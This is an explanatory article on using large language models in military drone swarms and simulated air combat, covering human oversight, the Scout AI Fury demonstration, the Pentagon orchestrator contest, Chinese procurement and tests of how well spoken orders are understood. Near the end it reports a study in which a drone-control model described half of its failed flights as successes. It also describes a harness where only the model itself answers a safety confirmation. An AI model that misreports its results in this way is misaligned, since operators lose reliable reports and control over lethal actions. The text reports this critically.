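# Large language models in drone swarms and air combat: testing, human oversight and the limits of autonomy

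## Drone swarms, language models and the decisions in a drone fight

A drone, also called an unmanned aerial vehicle or UAV, is an aircraft with no person on board. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that a person directs the group rather than each aircraft. Researchers, armed forces and companies now use large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, to turn a commander's words into tasks, divide those tasks among the drones in a swarm and, in simulated fights, choose tactics. A single drone attack involves many decisions, and a language model usually makes only some of them, while other software and people make the rest.

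### What counts as a swarm

*Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines a swarm as three or more drones, up to thousands. It lists several ways to control one. Planners can fix every flight path in advance, a ground station or a lead drone can direct the others, or the drones can share information and divide the tasks among themselves. Hundreds of drones in a light show may fly in perfect formation on fixed paths without reacting to each other, so a light show is hardly a swarm in the sense used here.

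*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, distinguishes between the orders that humans give, the algorithms that distribute the work, and the methods the drones use to carry it out together, such as following a leader or bidding for jobs. Only the orders come from a person, and the rest passes between machines. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for working out the group's behaviour from the rules inside each drone, so testing one drone thoroughly does not show how twelve will behave when they fly together.

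Most of what people call a drone swarm today is less advanced than the name suggests. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence institute, describes current technology as one operator controlling many vehicles. Live-fire trials have shown swarms "to an extent", but nobody has used them on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. When a sales document uses the word "swarm", or a government plan promises "AI-enabled swarms", readers can infer little about how much the drones decide for themselves.

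### Twelve drones and four levels of decision

An invented example helps distinguish the levels. A commander has a group of 12 drones: eight reconnaissance drones with cameras and four strike drones with one warhead each. An operator at a ground station is connected to the drones through an orchestrator, which is software that turns a person's order into tasks for several unmanned vehicles and tracks their progress. This orchestrator contains a language model. The commander's order is to find the rocket launcher that fired from the woods north of the river, stay clear of the village beside the woods, and attack nothing without approval.

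| Level | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission's aim | What should the group achieve, and what is off limits? | Find the launcher, avoid the village, no attack without approval |
| Task allocation | Which drone does which job? | Six reconnaissance drones search the woods, two watch the road, the strike drones wait south of the river |
| Manoeuvre | How should a drone move to do its job? | One drone circles a clearing to see under the trees |
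| Flight control | Which motor and control-surface settings keep it on course? | The autopilot corrects for a gust of wind |

Engineers divide these decisions in slightly different ways. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning module that turns mission objectives into flight paths, a navigation module that tracks the drone's position and keeps it on its path, and a control module that sets the motors. The planning module covers both allocation and manoeuvre. The survey *Large Language Model-Assisted UAV Operations and Communications* (Emami, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places the language model above all of these functions, as a coordinator that works from descriptions of the situation and passes structured tasks down, while the drones' own controllers still do the flying. In the example, the language model would write the second row of the table, and would have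 to interpret the first row correctly to do so.

The table has no row for the engagement decision, the decision to use force against a particular target, because every row contributes to it. The order determines what may count as a target, for example whether a lorry loaded with pipes counts as a rocket launcher. The allocation determines which vehicles anyone will consider. If it sends six drones to the woods and none to a nearby farmyard, nobody will consider the vehicles in the farmyard. The path of a reconnaissance drone determines whether its camera shows the operator a family car parked behind the launcher, and the place where a strike drone waits determines how many seconds remain to call off the strike. In the last moments of flight, the control software determines where the warhead lands.

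Ekelhof and Persi Paoli make the same point about armed forces in general. They argue that debates on autonomous weapons tend to focus too narrowly on human control at the moments when a weapon selects and attacks a target, since many people shape the use of force before then. Their example is the targeteer, a specialist who analyses and nominates targets. By nominating one target over others, the targeteer limits the commander's choices.

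The final approval still matters most because a person who refuses it stops the attack, which is a good reason to guard that step closely. But the commander in the example can only approve or refuse what the group has found and shown. If the language model misread the order and sent the drones to the wrong woods, the approval screen would look normal. A review should therefore not end just because someone claims that a model "only allocates search areas" and so has nothing to do with the use of force.

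### What a language model takes in and puts out

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The model takes a prompt as input, which in the example might contain the commander's order, each drone's position and battery level, and the standing rules for the area. It then generates more text piece by piece, each piece a plausible continuation of everything before it. A vision-language model also accepts images, so the prompt could include a picture from a drone's camera.

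*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build such models. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then refines it for particular uses. Developers can later supply newer or more specialised knowledge without retraining the model. In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and adds passages from them to the prompt.

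This design has several weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that models sometimes present false information as fact, can give different answers to the same input, and often do poorly at spatial tasks as basic as counting the objects in a scene. In a drone swarm, a model could report a launcher that does not exist, produce different plans from the same order, or count four vehicles as three. Their assessment dates from February 2026 and models change quickly, so reviewers can use it to decide what to test for, but they have to measure failure rates on the installed version.

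A language model's text cannot move a drone by itself. The model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, which are other software it can call, and let it work through a task in repeated steps. In the example, the model outputs a request for the list of available drones. The orchestrator runs the request and adds the answer to the prompt. The model then outputs an assignment, which the orchestrator passes on. When a drone reports a low battery, that report is also added to the prompt and the cycle continues. *Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander* (2025) describes this shift from passive text generators to agents and applies it to unmanned ground vehicles, with a vision-language model that observes the battlefield and a language model that plans. Such an agent's abilities depend heavily on its tools. Without a tool that releases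 weapons, the model cannot release one directly, but a bad assignment can still steer people towards the wrong target.

### How a controller trained by reinforcement learning differs

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. The controller starts out acting more or less at random in a simulator. Over very many attempts the training procedure makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that links each situation to an action. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, describe the goal as the policy that earns the greatest expected sum of rewards over time:

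$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less. $R$ matters most to a reviewer, because if the designers leave something out of both the reward and the simulator, training does not teach the controller to account for it.

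Such a controller usually takes in numbers (positions, speeds, angles) and puts out numbers (a heading, a throttle setting). It is fast and specialised, but it cannot take new instructions in ordinary language. In practice, it differs from a language model in its inputs, its outputs and the range of its training material. Both can be trained with reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training to reward a language model for answers that people prefer or that a program can verify.

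### From dogfights to written orders

Research on automated air combat goes back to the 1950s and for a long time relied on rules. Analysts interviewed pilots, modelled what the pilots did and wrote the model out as a script. Gorton and colleagues note that this process is laborious and that knowledge is lost between steps, which helped push the field towards machine learning. Most of that work before 2024 used reinforcement learning, and the best-known example is the AlphaDogfight Trials of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency.

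Eight teams spent less than a year training software to fly a simulated F-16 in dogfights, or one-on-one combat within visual range. An agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the final in August 2020 and then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5-0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the runner-up, a Lockheed Martin agent that also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5-0. The agent had two layers. The lower layer contained three separately trained policies. One sought a secure position behind the opponent, and the other two went for shots, one aggressively and one conservatively. The upper layer chose among the three 10 times a second, and the active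 policy set the throttle and control surfaces 50 times per simulated second. The agent therefore handled manoeuvre and flight control. There was nothing to allocate with one aircraft and one opponent, and the organisers had fixed the aim in advance.

The victories came under favourable conditions, in what the colonel who ran the programme called a "limited environment". The fights used only guns. Aviation Today (2020) reported that Heron's agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in real combat, and Pope and colleagues confirm that the simulator supplied all its data without sensor noise. Their agent was also sensitive to tiny numerical differences. The same network's outputs differed by about one part in a million when it ran on a different type of graphics processor. Repeated 50 times a second, such differences sometimes turned a win into a loss, and the team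 had to cut off the extra decimals to get consistent behaviour.

Air Force instructions tell pilots in training not to pass within 500 feet of another aircraft, for example, and limit the angles from which they may fire the gun. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, Heron's winning agent did not have to obey these instructions and gained an advantage from that. The software did what its training rewarded, so it was not faulty in the ordinary sense. Engineers can put a written rule into the reward, and Pope and colleagues did include penalties for flying too low or too close, but they have to translate each rule into a number by hand and train with it. Such a controller also provides no explanation for a given maneuver, and Gorton and colleagues describe the reasons for a neural network's actions as implicit.

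Researchers began using language models to fill these gaps. Emami and colleagues say the models can interpret an operator's intent, reason about operational rules and safety constraints, and explain actions in ordinary language. Each ability also has a weakness. For instance, an explanation is itself generated text, so it may sound reasonable without accurately describing how the choice was made.

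The use of written knowledge is the easiest of the three to picture. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes a tool that looks up passages in doctrine and tactics manuals and has a language model answer pilots' questions from them, with no internet connection. The tool does not fly aircraft. Three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated the answers to five questions, and the averages for the three models tested ran from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5. These results are promising, but three pilots and five questions are limited evidence. The pilots' main complaint was about the relevance of the retrieved passages, which the answers depend on.

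Researchers still use reinforcement learning for air combat. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, trained policies for simulated two-against-two fights beyond visual range. They replaced only the engagement part of a hand-written decision script and left collision avoidance and the return to base unchanged, which kept the system open to inspection. Other designs combine reinforcement learning with language models. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026), a video-game study, a language model reads the state of the game every five seconds and picks a strategy for a squad whose members learned to fight by reinforcement learning. In a similar design for the 12 drones, a language model would handle allocation, and trained controllers or ordinary autopilots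 would operate below it.

People who work with drones seem to favour a cautious use of language models. Emami and colleagues cite an earlier review that collected feedback from 52 practitioners. The practitioners' concerns about safety, performance and cost suggested that language models currently suit supporting roles better than direct control of safety-critical aircraft.

### Where the human stands

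Three phrases describe a person's position when a system uses force, and the 12 drones can illustrate each.

- **In the loop:** a person must approve each engagement. A reconnaissance drone finds the launcher, the orchestrator proposes a strike drone, and nothing attacks until the operator has approved that target.
- **On the loop:** a person can watch and stop an engagement. The strike drone starts its attack by itself, and the operator has 30 seconds to call it off.
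- **Out of the loop:** a person can do neither. Jamming cuts the radio link, and the strike drone attacks the first vehicle that matches a stored description.

The commander's order in the example permits only the first arrangement.

Whether a human is in, on or out of the loop depends on the decision, though, and a whole system seldom involves just one. The operator of the 12 drones may be in the loop for the attack, on the loop while the language model reassigns search areas, and out of the loop for flight control, which is too fast for any human. Saying that "a human is in the loop" therefore means little without specifying which decision the human makes. DARPA described a similar division after the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software would handle the dogfight while the pilot on board acted as a "battle manager" supervising several aircraft. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider direct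 control of every unit in a swarm impossible and even counterproductive, so the human role has to shift towards controlling the group as a whole. Governments disagree about how much of this still counts as human control.

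## Finding out what the model decides

Companies and armed forces seldom publish a list of the decisions people still make in their drone systems, and their descriptions can conflict. On 8 January 2026 the US military ran its first "Swarm Forge" experiment, in which a leader drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost at the same moment. The narrator of the official video said that the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, said that one human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026).

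Both accounts may be true. The operator may have picked the three tanks before the leader drone found them again with its camera. Or the narrator may have been describing what the military wants from a later version. A legal adviser would conclude from the video alone that a machine chose the targets, and from the contractor's account alone that a person did.

### Listing the decisions

A reviewer can find out what the model decides by following one order through one mission, from the commander's words to the last effect on the ground, and listing every point where events could have gone another way. For the 12 drones hunting the rocket launcher, the list would start with which woods to search, what counts as a launcher and which drones go. It would then cover which vehicle in the camera picture matches, whether the operator gets to see it, which strike drone attacks and when, what would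 stop the attack, and what happens if the warhead misses.

Defaults also belong on the list, though reviewers easily overlook them because nobody seems to be deciding anything. If the operator does not answer a strike proposal within 60 seconds, for example, the software might cancel the proposal, repeat it or go ahead with the strike, depending on what a programmer chose long before the mission.

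The reviewer then records who or what makes each decision: the operator, the language model, a controller trained by reinforcement learning, an ordinary program, or a designer who fixed the answer in advance. "The system" is too vague to be useful. If two of these contribute to a decision, the reviewer splits it into smaller decisions that each have a single maker. "Choosing the target", for instance, usually splits into describing what to attack and deciding which object fits the description.

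If people still disagree about whether the model decides something or merely passes it on, a replay can settle the question. Engineers rerun a recorded mission in a simulator, replace one of the model's outputs with a different but valid one, and see whether anything later in the chain corrects it. For example, they might replace the plan to search the woods with one that leaves out the northern half. If the drones fly the altered plan and the operator's screen looks normal, the model decides where the group searches, even if the manual describes it differently. If a separate program detects the gap and rejects the plan, the model and that program share the decision.

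The inventory needs three more columns: what information the decider had at the time, the last moment a person could have reversed the decision, and the evidence for the entry. The evidence column saves the most trouble later, because a mission log is much stronger evidence than a brochure, and after a few weeks of meetings it is hard to remember which entry came from which.

### Five roles for a language model

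In most designs, the lines marked "language model" fall into one of five patterns.

| Role | What the model produces | What people still decide | What other software still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator of orders | A machine-readable version of a person's order | The aim, the targets, who does what, and when | Checks the commands, works out paths, flies |
| Planner | A division of tasks and their sequence, for approval | The aim, and whether to accept the plan | Works out paths, flies, often recognises objects |
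| Tactical commander | New tasks or tactics during the fight | The aim and limits beforehand, and whether to step in | Manoeuvre and flight control |
| Adviser to a human | Options, forecasts and answers | Every order | Everything that moves a drone |
| Simulated opponent | The enemy's moves in a simulation | Every real operation, and what to learn from the simulation | Calculates movement and hits |

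The translator is assigned the narrowest job, but the job can grow without any change to the software. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, gave companies sample orders for a 2026 contest to build orchestrators, and Breaking Defense printed two of them. One reads "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". It names the vehicles and the formation, so a model only has to restate it in code. The other tells the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". It doesn't define a threat or specify what the vehicles should do when one crosses the line. A model that fills in both gaps is doing at least a planner's work. The reviewer should therefore ask whether the software refers undefined words to the commander, looks them up in a fixed list, or lets the model fill in the meaning.

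A planner becomes a tactical commander when its plans take effect without human approval. This often happens partway through a mission. A person approves the first plan, the situation changes, and the software reassigns the drones without further approval. The language model in the video-game study described earlier was a tactical commander from the start, because it picked a new strategy for its squad every five seconds and nobody could properly review 12 strategies a minute.

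A model that only advises formally leaves every order to a person, but it influences which options that person compares. The Brazilian tool that answers pilots' questions from doctrine manuals is a small example, and Chinese planners want something larger. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) values AI decision-support systems partly because they could compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. This is worrying because officers with weak judgement are also the least likely to notice bad advice.

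The simulated opponent affects real operations through what people and controllers learn by fighting it, even though it moves no real drones. If it never uses decoys, a strike plan can pass every test and then fail the first time a real enemy sets up an inflatable launcher as a decoy.

One model can hold several of these roles in a single afternoon, so the inventory assigns each decision separately, and the role only summarizes those assignments.

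### The Fury demonstration

The best-known public demonstration so far comes from Scout AI, a Californian start-up. Wired reported on it in February 2026, and TechSpot summarised the report. Someone entered one command into the company's software, Fury Orchestrator. A model with more than 100 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, planned the mission and handed parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters on an off-road vehicle and its drones. The smaller models sent commands to the driving and flight software. Within minutes the vehicle reached its waypoint and launched the drones, and seconds later one of them blew up the test target, a truck.

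In its press release, Scout AI (2026) describes one more step, in which Fury built a plan and submitted it to the commander, who had to approve it before anything moved. With that step added, the inventory looks roughly like this.

| Decision | Who or what settled it | What the public accounts leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy a truck | The person who gave the order | How precisely the order described the truck |
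| Which machine does what | The large model, with the commander's approval | How much of the plan the commander saw |
| Route | Mostly the models on the vehicles | Whether the approved plan fixed any paths |
| Which object is the truck | Software, using a drone's camera | How often it picks the wrong object |
| Start of the attack | Software | Whether a person could stop it, and for how long |
| Detonation | Software, then the impact itself | Which program gave the clearance |
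| Whether the strike worked | Fury | Whether a person checked |

Judging by TechEBlog's *Scout AI Fury Agentic Battlefield*, a person chose what kind of thing to destroy, since Fury takes orders to send a vehicle to a spot and launch drones against a specific target. But the software decided which object fit that order when one of the drones detected the truck. These two decisions are nearly the same on a test range with one obvious truck, but on a road with ordinary traffic, a drone following a lawful order could still hit a civilian van. Scout AI's release contains no figure for how often the recognition fails.

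The route depended on at least three things. The order gave the vehicle a destination, the models on board turned it into movements, and the machines' existing controllers did the steering. Flaherty explains in *Swarm control* that Fury reads a vehicle's technical documentation and generates instructions in the format that vehicle already accepts, leaving its flight controller unchanged. The language model therefore cannot make a drone unstable by miscalculating a motor speed, but it can still send the drone to the wrong place.

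It is hardest to tell what decided the detonation. According to TechSpot, one drone received "computational clearance" to set off its charge on impact, and no person intervened in real time. The phrase leaves unclear whether the clearance came from the large model, the smaller model on the drone or a conventional safety program. If the charge went off on contact, the decision that mattered was to start the final approach, because the detonation then needed no further decision. The last human decision in any of these accounts is the approval of the plan, minutes before the detonation and before any drone had found the truck.

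Scout AI says this arrangement keeps a human operator "in the loop for supervision". Supervision would put the operator on the loop at most, and the company does not describe any way to stop the attack. In a later funding announcement carried by Intelligence Community News, the company said it had demonstrated "a fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission executed by AI agents", presumably referring to the same event. Both descriptions fit if the commander approved the plan and the software did everything afterwards, but a reviewer who read only one would be misled.

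The demonstration was widely covered, but with very little independent observation. Scout AI filmed it and wrote the release. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* lists the company as its source, and Flaherty's article repeats several of the release's sentences almost word for word. TechSpot relays Wired's interview with Colby Adcock, the chief executive, without saying whether a reporter watched the strike. In an extract on OODA Loop, TechCrunch's reporters describe a later, invited tour of the company's training operations at a military base and a plan to begin with logistics and move on to autonomous weapons. Their visit supports the claim that Scout AI trains such software on real terrain, but it does not confirm who or what cleared the detonation.

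The claim that the mission ran "without scripted control, CGI, or manual operating" rests on Scout AI's word. It may well be true, but one filmed success doesn't show how often the system fails, and the company has not disclosed how many attempts came before it. In the Wired report, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, considers military AI necessary for the United States to stay competitive but finds it hard to verify that such models behave reliably and securely. Scout AI itself estimated that Fury needed at least another year of development.

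Better evidence probably exists. Flaherty reports that Scout AI's engineers record spoken notes during field tests and use a commercial tool to line them up with the video and vehicle data. A test officer could ask for those records, including those from failed runs, and use them to fill in most of the table's right-hand column.

### The Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge

Scout AI calls Fury an "autonomous vehicle orchestrator", a term the Pentagon had used a month earlier. On 13 January 2026, DIU (2026) launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, offering up to $100 million. The software was to turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for unmanned vehicles of any make. According to Defense One (2026), the group is essentially a renamed Replicator, the earlier programme that tried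 to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly and missed a key August goal. The new contest addressed the next problem of how one person can direct them all.

Companies had until 25 January to apply, and those the Pentagon selected had to be ready to start testing within 10 days. They would then work through increasingly difficult rounds over six months, and any company that failed one would drop out.

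Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said this person must always understand what the system is doing and why. The more concrete guidance for companies required software to keep working when the connection came and went, and to show operators accurately what they could still control, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is a good requirement that testers can check. But neither statement specifies which decisions the human makes, and an operator can understand exactly what a swarm is doing without having any say in it.

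The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes the contest's five phases, which progress from moving vehicles to finding targets and finally attacking them. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that they were worried about generative AI in weapons. They wanted it to translate commands but not to control the drones' behaviour.

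OpenAI's role reportedly followed that line. The company worked with two defence firms that the Pentagon had selected. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or authorising targets. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI, by contrast, were reportedly working on the whole project.

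The limit on OpenAI's role is meaningful, but it may not hold by itself. It was described by two people who spoke anonymously, and no contract or technical description is public. Translating an order like the one about Line Bravo also requires interpretation. If OpenAI's model turns "threat" into "any vehicle", it widens the set of things the drones may react to, even though nobody has given it authority over targets. StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge* reports that OpenAI would supply only an open-source version of its model, with some help installing it. A partner can run such a model on its own computers, where OpenAI cannot see what it is used for. Any enforcement would then fall to the partner and the Pentagon, so a reviewer should look for the limit in the partner's software, for example in a fixed list of commands the model can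 issue.

Google notified the government on 11 February that it would not continue in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, although its submission had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision came after an ethics review. The review probably influenced the decision, but the records do not show that it was the only reason.

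Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal, while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on military uses of its models. A company can object to some uses of its models in weapons and still want to build the part that receives the commander's orders. Whether that position is consistent depends on what other software does with the orders and where a person has to approve them.

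The six months ended in the summer without a published result. On 19 November 2026 the department announced that it had "advanced" the programme, and a Navy SEAL working on it said that the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department would release the results once the challenge was complete. By early December it had named no winners. No test scores are public, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether any entrant's software interpreted its orders correctly or how it handled ambiguous ones.

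### What China has documented

Chinese work on language models for drone swarms is at least as hard to assess, because nearly all the public evidence consists of documents about systems. A patent shows that somebody described an invention, but the invention may not work. A tender shows that a military unit wanted to buy something, and a contract shows that a supplier agreed to provide it. A research paper can show that a method worked in the authors' own tests, usually in simulation. Proving that the armed forces have fielded a system would require something like footage of an exercise or a captured drone.

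Reuters examined hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records for an October 2025 investigation, which NDTV carried as *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. The most relevant patent it found is a filing from Beihang University, known for military aviation research, that uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions. The swarm is meant to counter "low, slow, small" threats, military shorthand for drones and light aircraft, so its targets are mostly other drones. Reuters also found about two dozen tenders and patents for drones that recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help, but these concern AI in general, and much of that work needs no language model. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had built all of these products.

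The tenders show demand for DeepSeek models. Reuters saw a dozen tenders from PLA bodies in 2025 that indicated their use, and one that mentioned Alibaba's rival model, Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens over six months and found that private firms had won most of the contracts. They note that the procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these tenders are a tiny share of what the PLA buys. The closest match to an orchestrator is a request for a DeepSeek-enabled command and control system for a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles, described by McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They cite it while arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, but acknowledge that public tenders cannot support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has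 adopted.

Probasco and colleagues examined an older and larger collection of more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. One asked for simultaneous control of more than 80 aircraft over distances of more than 200 miles. That is a swarm, but their description doesn't connect it to a language model. The collection ends just before DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, so it largely predates the surge of interest that Reuters and Cheung and Lau describe.

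Chinese researchers have published papers on language models in most of the five roles. Cheung and Lau cite one on swarm decision-making and another on drone "game confrontation", a Chinese term for simulated contests between two sides. The most quoted result concerns the adviser role. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is odd, because 48 hours would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, too little time to study a battle plan. It would also help to know how much of the assessing the language model did and how much ordinary simulation software did.

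Some of the most useful evidence comes from sceptical Chinese military experts. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms. They think its V3 model suits these platforms better, but report that it reasons less deeply and sometimes produces risky tactical output, such as over-aggressive target assignments. The size comparison is puzzling, since DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the full versions have the same number of parameters. The complaint about target assignments is more specific and concerns task allocation, the job an orchestrator would give to a language model. Other Chinese evaluations report unstable response times, results that were hard to reproduce under network stress, and samples too small for statistical confidence.

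The closest thing to a finished product is the P60, a military vehicle that the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025. It can carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour and is "powered by DeepSeek". It is unclear from that phrase whether the model drives, plans or just talks to the crew, and Norinco did not answer Reuters' questions. The P60 is also a single ground vehicle. No public document shows a Chinese unit operating a drone swarm under a language model's direction, and Cheung and Lau call the military's adoption of DeepSeek "nascent". But the PLA keeps its classified purchases out of these collections, and it would probably classify a working swarm.

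## Checking that orders are understood

No scores from the Orchestrator challenge are available, so most public evidence on how well language models understand drone orders comes from university tests. Nearly all of these tests use civilian tasks, such as looking for fires or survivors, and most of the drones are simulated. The tests are still useful to a reviewer, because an order to search a wood passes through much the same software whether the drones are looking for a lost hiker or a rocket launcher.

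### From a spoken order to a task

Suppose the commander of the 12 drones says, "Drone four, search the north wood until sixteen hundred and stay clear of the village." The order goes through six steps before the drone moves.

| Step | Result in the example | A typical fault | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | The order in written words | "Drone for" instead of "drone four" | An odd transcript, if anyone reads it |
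| Extraction | Aim, place, time and constraint | The software drops the village | An empty field, if the format has one |
| Conversion | A search command for drone 4, with an area, an end time and a no-go zone | The wrong wood, in perfect format | Usually not before the read-back |
| Validation | Accept, reject or ask | A wrong but permitted command gets through | Test orders with known answers |
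| Read-back | The software repeats the task to the operator | It repeats the operator's words, not its own reading of them | The operator agrees and the drone does something else |
| Dispatch | The drone receives the task and reports | The software takes "accepted" for "done" | The report and the flight record disagree |

In the dictation tests of *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), every speech recogniser handled normal speech easily, but four left out 26–32% of the words when people whispered, as a soldier near the enemy might. In one of those four cases, the testers' audio set-up lost the words before they reached the model, so a test should include the real microphone and radio. Invented words are harder to notice than missing ones. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), OpenAI's widely used Whisper recogniser writes plausible sentences even when the audio contains no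 speech, and no later step can tell them from real ones. An open microphone could therefore produce an order that nobody gave.

Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), a Swedish team, tested the whole path from speech to swarm command in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*. They used artificial voices with 11 accents and had a small language model repair Whisper's transcription mistakes from context. For example, it changes "drone too" to "drone two". With these repairs, the system got both the action and the target (the drone that should carry it out) right in 70% of commands in clean audio and 63% in noise, up from 51% and 42% without them. In clean audio, it got the action right in 92% of commands but the target in only 75%. The team deliberately made the test hard, for instance by leaving the target out of some commands, and has not yet tried the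 system with real operators.

Extraction sorts an order's words into fields. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Please fly over the building complex and take photos", which becomes a flight command, coordinates and a camera action. Military orders also contain a purpose and a desired end state. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) lists "Enemy neutralized within the operational area" as an end state that software can extract from an order. A program can copy that phrase into the right field even if nobody has settled whether "neutralized" includes driving the enemy away.

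Output in the correct format is poor evidence that a model has understood an order. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which eight language models filled in fixed fields from 300 ordinary dialogues, none of them about drones. The best model's output was in valid format 99.9% of the time, but only 86.5% of its values for places, times and names were right. Another model also reached 99.9% for format but got fewer than half of the names right. In a demonstration of the same team's drone system, the pilot did not say how many drones to send, and the software set the number to one. The pilot noticed and asked for five.

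Validation can stop some of these mistakes. Ameri and colleagues' rules reject actions that the drone cannot perform at the time, such as landing when it is already on the ground. If the language model's confidence is low, the software asks the operator to repeat or confirm the command, and critical commands such as "abort" always need confirmation. The model generates this confidence score itself, so a test officer should check that low scores go with mistakes. The system still wrongly executed critical commands at a rate of 7% in clean audio and 15% in noise, though no human was there to answer the confirmation questions.

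The software must also recognise when an order needs clarification. In *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025), the better of two models correctly distinguished ambiguous instructions from clear ones in 82.5% of cases. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) warn in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* that clarifying questions that are hard to answer can lead to wrong or uncertain answers.

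Read-back comes from air traffic control, where pilots repeat an instruction and the controller listens for differences. In one example from *SCOPE* (2026), the controller gives heading 330 and the pilot reads back 30. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) contrasts a pilot who says "five thousand feet" instead of four thousand with one who merely says "ehm". Both mistakes add equally to a count of wrong words, but only the first could cause a collision. Testers should therefore weigh mistakes by their consequences and score each field separately. The speech model in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) scored 0.955 out of 1 at picking out call signs but only about 0.67 for commands and their values, although inconsistent labels explain part of the gap. The Swedish system, by contrast, was weaker on call signs.

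With drones, the software reads the order back and a person listens. The software should compose the read-back from the command it is about to send, because a read-back made from the transcript only shows that it transcribed the speech correctly. A person also has to receive the read-back. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a system in which, before a dangerous command, the server sends the question "are you sure?" to the language model that issued the command, and no person sees it.

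Of the same study's 1,037 scored flights, nearly all of them simulated, 124 failed, and the model reported half of those failures as successes. In 23 cases it had misread a true message, most often the word "success", which meant that the drone had accepted a command, not that it had arrived. In five, the server's status was wrong, and in the other 34, nothing from the server supported the model's claim. Confirmation that a drone has done its task should therefore come from flight data.

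### Free text or a fixed list of commands

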